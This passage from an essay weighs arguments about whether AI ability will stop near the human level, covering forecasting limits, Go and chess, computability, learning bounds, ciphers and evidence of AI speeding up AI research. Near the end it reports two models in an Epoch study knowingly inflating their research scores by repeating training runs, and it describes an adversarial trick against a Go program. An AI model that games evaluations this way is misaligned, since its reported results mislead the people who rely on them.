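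Computer simulations already handle thousands of variables. A written-out model is easy to correct. Someone who had modelled Poland's economy could add the government's caution as a fourth factor and run the model again. A machine could also investigate several questions in parallel and combine the answers. Sotala describes a forecaster who had to estimate whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The forecaster worked through his questions one at a time, looking into how long polonium lasts in a body and then into who might have put it there and how.

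Sotala doesn't think adding memory chips would be enough. People with good working memories may mainly be better at ignoring irrelevant information, and engineers would have to find out how to build that ability. He expected mathematics to be among the easier fields for machines, because they could combine programs that check proofs with a learned sense of which steps are worth trying. That prediction has held up well. AI's work in mathematics was part of Clark's evidence that the singularity had begun.

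### The limits of prediction

Lawrence thinks the world itself limits what any mind can do. An early draft of Sotala's paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quotes his argument that small uncertainties grow as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Since intelligent decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence concludes that there is probably "a limit on the degree to which an entity can be intelligent".

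A simple model of the weather shows how severe this can be. Suppose that any error in measuring today's weather doubles every *d* days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown from *e* to *E*. Then the longest useful forecast is

T = d × log₂(E/e).

If errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a hundredfold, the forecast horizon T is about 13 days. Making the instruments 1,000 times more precise adds only about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000). A cleverer forecaster with perfect equations but the same instruments would still be limited to about 13 days.

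History may be even harder to predict. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. No forecaster in 1870, however intelligent, could have known what to expect, because the facts that mattered did not exist yet.

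Sotala accepts all this and agrees that no machine could make a single plan that covers every possibility. But the limit on prediction can still be well above what people currently achieve. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, the superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better and always saying 50% earns 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and the others scored 0.37. The superforecasters had no secret information, and some spent only a few hours a day forecasting. Most participants were therefore a long way from the limit, although the superforecasters may have been much closer to it. For political events three to five years away, accuracy falls towards chance, and machines may not be able to improve it much.

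The limit can also move. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Forecasts improved after people learned what to measure, even though physics had not changed.

A machine also doesn't need to see far ahead to do better than people. The superforecasters showed no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001. But once such an event has happened, they can answer questions like whether the United States will threaten military action if the Taliban don't hand over Osama bin Laden. Chaos would upset the plans of a machine's rivals as well as its own, so a machine that responded to each surprise a little faster and better than they did could beat them without a long-term plan.

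### Chess and Go as a test

Games let us check what happens when machines reach the human level, because someone wins and someone loses. In chess, IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress did not stop there. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has achieved, while the best programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on lists for computers. In the standard rating system, a player who is *D* points weaker expects to score

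1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A gap of 718 points gives about 0.016, so Carlsen at his best could expect three draws and 97 defeats in 100 games. This is a rough estimate, because humans and computers get their ratings against different opponents.

In Go, machines passed the human level much faster. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Professionals who watched thought some of its moves were creative and new. AlphaGo had learned from human games and by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. Go programs did not slow down when they reached the human level, as they should have if there were a natural barrier there.

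Chess programs do seem to be approaching a limit. When the best of them play each other at a slow pace from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers make them start from lopsided positions to get some wins. The likely reason is that perfect play leads to a draw, and a program that never loses can't improve on that. This limit comes from the rules of chess and is far above Carlsen's level. The limit in noughts and crosses is low enough for a bright seven-year-old to reach.

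These results rule out the idea that learning from examples stops improving at the level of the best humans. They don't refute Valiant, who already accepted that machines might become superior to us in many ways. AlphaGo Zero had only the first of his three pillars, learning from examples, and nobody could explain anything to it. Games also suit machines unusually well, because a computer can simulate them perfectly.

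Even in Go, machines became far better than humans on average without becoming better at everything. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board. Most club players would have noticed the danger. The program had probably met few such positions in training, and PAC learning offers no guarantee for cases unlike the ones a learner has seen. Another program, not Pelrine, had discovered the trick by playing more than a million games against the one he beat.

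## Whether the same kind of ability allows large differences in amount

In principle, Pelrine could have found the trick himself by playing a million games against the program. At an hour a game and ten games a day, that would have taken him about 274 years. People and machines can both learn by playing, but only a machine could play enough games to find the trick that way. Valiant, Deutsch and Hall each argue in their own way that people and machines share, or will share, one kind of ability. That could be true even if machines have vastly more of that ability than people do.

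### What universality proves

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape divided into squares, each with room for one symbol. At every step it reads a square, looks up the rule for that symbol and its own current state, writes a symbol, moves one square along and changes state. Turing realised that the table is itself a string of symbols, so someone can write it on the tape of another machine. A universal machine keeps three things on its tape: the other machine's table, its current state and a copy of its tape. To imitate one step, it

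1. finds the square that the other machine would be reading,
2. searches the table for the rule that applies, and
3. changes the copied tape and the recorded state as the rule requires.

A universal Turing machine simulates another Turing machine step by step until that machine would have stopped, and then it has the same answer. Since this works for every Turing machine, the universal one can compute anything that any of them can.

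A patient clerk with pen and paper could follow the same three instructions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, this clerk can calculate exactly what a Turing machine can. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends a stronger version that covers every physical process. Suppose someone encodes a message in a set of particles, drops them into a black hole and decodes the radiation that eventually comes out. If the stronger thesis is right, even this process computes nothing that the clerk couldn't. Fox concludes that no machine, however intelligent, can compute anything a Turing machine can't, and that it could only compute the same things with fewer resources.

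In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith still deny that human-level AI follows from this. But anyone who agrees with Valiant that machines can do whatever people do has to ask how much the cost matters.

### What a simulation costs

A clerk who does one step a second would need about 31,700 years to finish a program of a trillion (10¹²) steps. If she had started when people were drawing lions on the walls of the Chauvet cave in France, she would be finishing about now. Even if she slipped only once in every million steps, she would make a million mistakes. A processor that does a billion steps a second would finish the same program in about 17 minutes.

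Valiant requires a method to run in polynomial time, but this doesn't exclude such a computation. A method that takes n³ steps is polynomial, and for n = 10,000 it takes 10¹² steps. Cognitive scientists often apply a stricter standard. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the "Tractable Cognition thesis" that human capacities include only what people can do in a realistic time with the resources they have. By that standard, a calculation that takes 31,700 years isn't a human ability.

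Valiant makes the comparison with computers, which are equal in Turing's sense but differ in memory and clock rate. Those differences can be enormous. The ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second and keep twenty ten-digit numbers in its working memory. The fastest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion operations a second. A job that takes one of them a second would take the ENIAC more than six million years, even if it had enough memory.

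Valiant says the parameters of an educable system may include limits on training time and on how many rules it can learn. The definition of educability doesn't specify how high these limits can be, so two systems could both be fully educable and still differ as much as the ENIAC and a modern supercomputer. Evolution has largely fixed the limits for people, but engineers can keep raising them for machines.

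Differences in the time and memory needed can also grow with the size of the problem. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the obvious method keeps track of 2ⁿ numbers for n quantum bits. For 300 quantum bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Both kinds of computer can solve the same problems in principle, but a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers that no known method could factor on an ordinary computer within the remaining lifetime of the sun.

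### Seven items or a million

A similar question applies to memory. Hall writes that we feel like "slow Turing machines with short tapes". The human Mind's Eye is also small, and a rule can apply to several things only if they are in it together.

Imagine two educable agents that know the same rules and have to check a country's million regulations for conflicts. One can keep about seven regulations in mind at once, as a person might, and the other can keep all million. The first agent can get surprisingly far by writing the regulations on cards and looking at a few at a time. For example, she can find exact duplicates by sorting the cards alphabetically, which puts identical ones next to each other. Sorting a million cards takes about 20 million comparisons, so at one a second she would finish in under eight months.

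Other conflicts are harder to find. Two regulations might contradict each other while using quite different words, and three or four might be impossible to obey together even though any two are compatible. If there is no shortcut, she has to check every combination. The table assumes one check a second without a break.

| Regulations in each combination | Number of checks | One person | Eight billion people |
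|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 500 billion | 15,800 years | About a minute |
| Three | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 billion years | 8 months |
| Four | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.3 million billion years | 165,000 years |

Working together, 16,000 people could check every pair of regulations in a year. Checking every set of three would take all of humanity doing nothing else, and even that wouldn't be enough for sets of four. People would look for a shortcut, such as grouping the regulations by subject, and much of human ingenuity consists of finding such shortcuts.

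Having every regulation in one scene saves the second agent from fetching cards, but it still has just as many combinations to check. If it could also do a billion billion checks a second, it would finish the combinations of four in under 12 hours, but the combinations of five would take it 264 years. So although it would be a billion billion times as fast as a person, in a lifetime it could handle combinations only three regulations larger than she can. Whether that is a big advantage depends on how many serious conflicts involve two, three or four regulations, which nobody can work out from the definition of educability.

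Colleagues help most when a task divides into parts. In 1922 the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that 64,000 people, each doing the sums for one part of the globe, could just keep pace with the world's weather. But if every step of the trillion-step computation depends on the one before, a thousand clerks taking turns would still need 31,700 years.

### How many examples every learner needs

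Some limits apply to every learner, regardless of its speed or memory. One depends on how flexible the learner's candidate rules are. Suppose a doctor is looking for the temperature above which patients need treatment. With a single patient, she can find a threshold that fits whether or not that patient needs treatment, but with two, no threshold would have her treat the cooler patient and not the hotter one.

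A class of rules *shatters* a set of examples if, for every way of labelling those examples yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size *d* of the largest set it shatters. It is 1 for the doctor's thresholds and 20 for the lily rules with 20 attributes.

In 1989 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Valiant himself proved that a PAC learner needs a number of examples of at least the order of

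(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where "of the order of" means up to a constant factor. Each part of the formula has a simple explanation.

- On a set that the rules shatter, the labels a learner has seen tell it nothing about the rest. Suppose that d − 1 such examples share a total probability of 4ε, and that one uninformative example has all the remaining probability. A learner that has seen fewer than half of the d − 1 must guess the others, and will get about half of its guesses wrong, so its error will be more than ε on average. Seeing half of them takes about (d − 1)/(8ε) examples.
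- Suppose that one rare case makes up slightly more than ε of the world. A learner that has never met it may get it wrong. As with a rare side effect in a drug trial, the learner needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples to keep the chance of missing it down to δ.

For the lilies, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first argument gives a minimum of about 48 flowers and the second about 90. So no learner, human or machine, could guarantee success for every mixture of flowers with fewer than about 90. The simple method of striking out attributes needs at most 532, so a superintelligence that started from the same candidate rules could reduce the number of flowers needed by a factor of about six at most.

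That limits how clever a learner can be, but a machine could still get ahead in two ways. A learner that already knows more can consider fewer rules, which lowers *d*. A botanist who knows that only petals and scent matter needs far fewer flowers than a beginner. A machine can also see more examples. Someone who saw a new example every second, 16 hours a day for 80 years, would see about 1.7 billion. If *d* were a billion and the permitted error 1%, the first argument implies that a learner would need about 12.5 billion, which would take a person more than seven such lifetimes. The same bound applies to a machine, but it could see that many examples in far less time if a thousand copies of a program divided the work and pooled what they saw.

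### Ciphers

With ciphers, the difficulty is computation rather than a shortage of examples. Suppose that a cipher encodes messages using a secret key of 128 binary digits, and an eavesdropper has examples of messages with their encoded versions. Each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys gives one candidate rule. By the formula that gave 532 flowers, 1,867 examples would be enough to learn the rule with the same accuracy and confidence. But the eavesdropper still has to find a key that fits them. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and cryptographers believe that no practical method does much better against a good cipher.

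This belief depends partly on an open question in computer science known as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check can also be solved quickly. A finished sudoku is quick to check, for example, but solving one can take a long time. If P equals NP, there is a polynomial-time method for learning ciphers, though it might be too slow to use. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof of this wouldn't guarantee that any particular cipher is safe.

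In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that he didn't expect people or machines to settle whether P equals NP in his lifetime. That November, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Valiant had posed the VP versus VNP problem in 1979, as Michael Parekh notes in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026). After the proofs, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

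So the limit may well be permanent, and machines may soon prove part of it, but people aren't necessarily close to it. Cryptographers spent years testing the new "post-quantum" standards, which they designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models then found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack weakens the mathematics only slightly and poses no practical risk today. AI companies have also privately told the American government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, Parekh reports, and the National Security Agency has urged organisations to upgrade immediately. As of late November 2026, no AI had publicly broken a widely used cipher. But if people had already reached the limit, machines couldn't have found weaknesses that people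 had missed.

Fortnow adds that AI already brings most of the benefits people hoped for if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. Even if a problem is hard in the worst case, a better method can still bring large gains in typical cases.

### A claimed proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that intractability stops machines well short of the human level. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw on perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program below a certain length that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and she doesn't even have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a proof by contradiction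 that this is still intractable:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver gets examples labelled yes or no. Either some short, fast program labels them all correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this is intractable.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for her own task.
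3. Someone could then give her method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance in place of human behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If the program did better than chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

They conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy", which can seem human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

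In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a reply since published in the same journal, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the mistake in the third step. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on arbitrary examples, because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. If the proof worked, replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs" would prove that machines can't learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection on which they have succeeded since 2012. It would even prove that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The theorem does establish that no efficient learner can learn every pattern that an efficient process can generate, but this was already well known, and Guerzhoy cites Valiant's 1984 paper for it.

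Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow many procedures, so human behaviour may include patterns as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and usually carry out such procedures on paper. Learning may become easy if the records include what they wrote down. If the records leave out a secret key, we can't conclude anything interesting about machines from their failure to learn the pattern.

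Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P equals NP or their appearance was exponentially unlikely.

This reply succeeds against the proof, although Guerzhoy says it doesn't show that human-like AI is possible. Even a valid proof would have been about imitating people, not matching their abilities. AlphaGo Zero, for example, never imitated human players. A machine could never pass Dr Ingenia's test and still outperform people in the abilities that determine who has power.

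### Kind, amount and power

Machine ability therefore still has a limit in kind. If the physical version of the Church–Turing thesis is true, machines will never compute anything that a person with endless time and paper couldn't. Hall's hopeful conclusion that people could learn whatever machines discover also depends on having "world enough and time".

Power, however, usually depends on who gets the answer soon enough to use it. During the Second World War, a British clerk with unlimited time could have tried every setting of the German army's Enigma cipher machine. But there were about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings, and the Germans chose a new one every day. At one a second, trying them all would have taken her about five trillion years. Turing helped to design machines that quickly ruled out most of the settings, and these gave Britain an advantage it could not have gained from a clerk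 who could find the right setting only in principle.

Hall compares a growing mind to a growing animal. A small animal eats in nibbles and a large one in gulps, but given enough time the small one could eat all the same food. That is true if each has its own field, but if they share one, there may be nothing left for the small animal.

### People with machines

Valiant's defenders can reasonably reply that this comparison is unfair, because nobody does a trillion steps by hand. A person with a laptop can finish the computation in minutes, just as a person with a crane can lift a car. Educability has helped humans make tools and learn to use them, as when Britain used machines to break Enigma. On this view, machines should be compared with people who have machines of their own, and most of the difference in speed and memory then disappears.

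This works well for tools that carry out steps somebody has already chosen. It works less well when the person has to keep making decisions, because the rest of the work has to wait for her. Suppose a project takes her 1,000 hours and a computer can take over 99% of it. Even if the computer's share took no time, her ten hours would remain, so the project could go at most 100 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A machine that did the whole project would have no such limit. She could match it only by handing over her last ten hours too, and those are likely to include deciding what to do and checking the result.

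The reply also assumes that the machines will do what their users want, since otherwise people couldn't count the machines' speed and memory as their own. But if the machines will do that, even one far beyond the human level would add to human power, and people wouldn't need a limit on machine ability to protect them.

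## Whether machine learning and self-improvement are levelling off

If machines stop improving near the human level, it hardly matters how far apart two educable systems could be in principle. Progress might stall because machines still lack part of what makes people educable, or because each improvement that AI helps to find makes the next one harder to find.

### How educable machines are now

In 2024 Valiant judged that AI systems had only the first of his three pillars, but this is out of date for the second pillar as well as the third. Language models can use what people explicitly tell them. For example, someone can invent a card game, type out the rules and play it with a model straight away.

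The models mostly lack a way to keep what they learn. Training sets the billions of numbers that store a model's knowledge, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The rules of the card game are only in the model's *context*, the text it is working on, and the next conversation starts without them. Developers get around this by having models write notes and read them later. A model with notes is similar to an employee who forgets everything overnight but keeps an excellent diary. She can look up her colleagues' names every morning, but she never builds up the skill that comes from practice.

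Developers could instead keep training a model on the data it handles while in use. But a neural network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned before, because the same numbers store both. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since the 1980s, and they call the attempt to overcome it *continual learning*.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks this weakness explains why models that do brilliant work still can't hold down most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. He also says that one of the key differences between humans and current AI is that people learn new video games much faster.

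Machines are getting better at games, though. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This result measures how well the models play, not how quickly they learn. The game has been on sale for years, and the models may have read some of the extensive advice players have written about it. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the newsletter, also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff.

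### Children and language models

The gap is widest in *sample efficiency*, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read about 100 million words. Llama 3.1 405B, the 2024 model that competed well against experienced debaters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

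The comparison is unfair to both sides. A child also sees, touches and gets corrected, and she starts with a brain that evolution has prepared for language, so in PAC learning terms she has fewer candidate rules to choose from. The model learns a good deal of law, chemistry and computer programming in dozens of languages, which no child does. But even after allowing generously for these differences, the gap is very large.

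Machines learn far less from each example than people do, but this isn't evidence for a human-level limit, because the human brain proves that better learning is possible. Machines have still overtaken people at many tasks by learning from far more examples. That doesn't work when examples are scarce, as they are for someone learning the habits of one small firm. But if an engineer closed the gap, the resulting machine would surpass the human level, because it would learn as much from a page as a person does and would have read 100,000 times as many pages.

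### A simple model of self-improvement

AI systems now help to build their successors, so their ability affects how fast that ability grows. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems to do AI research. The simplest model of the feedback is

dA/dt = A^p,

where dA/dt is the speed at which *A* increases and *p* is the strength of the feedback. If *A* starts at 1, the solutions for three values of *p* are:

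- for *p* = 1/2, A = (1 + t/2)², which is quadratic growth;
- for *p* = 1, A = e^t, which is exponential growth;
- for *p* = 2, A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

| Time | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

The difference shows in the doubling times. With *p* = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. With *p* = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's example of computers that design faster computers. With *p* = 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

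Even in that slowest case, *A* eventually passes any given level, although its percentage growth keeps falling. Diminishing returns therefore do not imply a limit, though people often infer one from them.

To put in a limit *K*, we can write

dA/dt = A(1 − A/K).

This gives the S-shaped *logistic* curve. When *A* is 1% of *K*, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no limit. At t = 2, ability is 7.39 with no limit, 7.34 with a limit of 1,000 and 6.95 with a limit of 100. A researcher whose tests are accurate to within 10% couldn't tell these apart. By t = 10, the three figures are 22,026, 957 and just under 100.

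### Felten on growth rates

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero. In exponential growth, however fast, the doubling time is constant. Computers, for example, doubled in speed and capacity about every 18 months for some fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase. Felten says that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially, and that even growth that fast need not reach infinity in a finite time.

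Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. World output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over a longer period almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. Population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano accepted that growth rates can't rise for ever, but asked whether there is still room for them to reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity.

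Felten is right about the literal singularity, but few people who worry about machines base their concern on one. An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, while one growing at 100% doubles every year. Even the faster economy stays finite, but a parliament that took two years to pass a law would find it four times as large as when it began.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

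David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a careful argument that self-improvement will slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

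That claim requires remarkably fast growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. In one model of Bostrom's, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary and says they need correspondingly strong evidence. That evidence has to show that growth will stay fast through many doublings, not just that it is fast now.

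His cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to population growth that became infinite in 2026, and the title of their article named the day, Friday 13 November. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that day. The example is a good warning about extending curves, but Christiano also uses it to show that growth can speed up for thousands of years before it slows. And population growth slowed largely because people chose to have smaller families, while a company that can pay for more copies of a useful program has no similar reason to stop.

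Thorstad's stronger argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but companies needed far more researchers and money to make up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

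In all these examples people did the research, and the number of researchers didn't depend on how good the product was. We can put this into the growth model. Suppose that with a fixed amount of research the percentage growth of *A* falls in proportion to A^(−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β),

so *p* is below one and the doublings get slower, as Thorstad expects. Now let AI do the research, and suppose that the amount of useful research it does grows as A^λ. Then

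dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the doublings get faster, and if it is smaller, they get slower.

Thorstad's example of computer chips supports his argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes chips about three million times better. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that time, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before, which makes β about 0.2. If AI research is similar, self-improvement will speed up as long as each doubling in ability lets AI systems do at least 15% more useful research. Drug research supports his argument better, because its productivity fell more than fortyfold and medicine didn't become three million times better. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chip research or drug research, and β may rise as the easy improvements run out.

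Thorstad is right that nobody had shown by 2024 that growth would stay fast. But his argument is about the speed of growth, and is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

### How much AI research AI does

The companies have since begun to publish figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July. According to IT之家, Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least real collaboration with AI.

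The company was therefore using its own product to grade that same product. Because a share can't exceed 100%, the measure must also level off eventually, even if Claude's ability keeps growing. And a rise from 1% to 26% in six months could happen without research going much faster, if Claude mainly took over tasks that hadn't been delaying anyone.

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research teams were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. But OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't speed up by as much as these figures,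 because research has many potential bottlenecks. It adds that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

The agents performed unevenly in the company's November figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving *inference*, the running of a finished model.

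### Is progress speeding up?

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

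The published estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

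All of this is evidence against levelling off, but outsiders can't examine most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, reports that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anyone estimating λ and β would need such an analysis.

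The public data can also be explained in more than one way. A user on the forum LessWrong redrew the main graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it fitted quite well with one big jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This interpretation changes the forecast, because a company can't count on another such jump every year.

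Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons roughly as follows.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast for the total to double. If each used to contribute half, they must be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
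2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, progress goes with the square root of labour. So two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten.

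This agrees surprisingly well with the informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that their own speed-up is about twelvefold. Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her calculation takes Thorstad's point about harder ideas into account, and it can also support a more cautious conclusion. Anthropic got the equivalent of ten days' work out of each researcher every day, but its models improved only twice as fast. Doubling the pace of new methods again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and more if ideas get harder to find, unless the company also found much more computing power for experiments. AI labour can grow that quickly for a while. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about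 $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer, which is faster than factories can increase the supply of chips.

### Can AI make a discovery in AI research?

If AI speeds up research but people supply all the ideas, self-improvement still depends on people. Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with the ideas themselves. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. The standard to match was SDPO, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

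Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, or 35% if one ignores how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by adapting known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, since some runs score better by chance. If a useless method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

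Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, so the task for them was closer to recall than invention. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without citing the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, it didn't match the paper's result. This last case tests Valiant's second pillar and shows that models can have that ability to very different degrees. A model that can follow the rules of a new card game may still be unable to get the full benefit of a method from a written description.

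The test was hard because Epoch chose a published success as its standard, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. A human team with the same budget might well have failed too. The test also covered only one discovery. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better on the task than models would have done a year earlier.

These results are compatible with METR's, because METR measured a company in which people choose the problems and agents do much of the work, while Epoch tested agents without people.

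### Patel's answers to his critics

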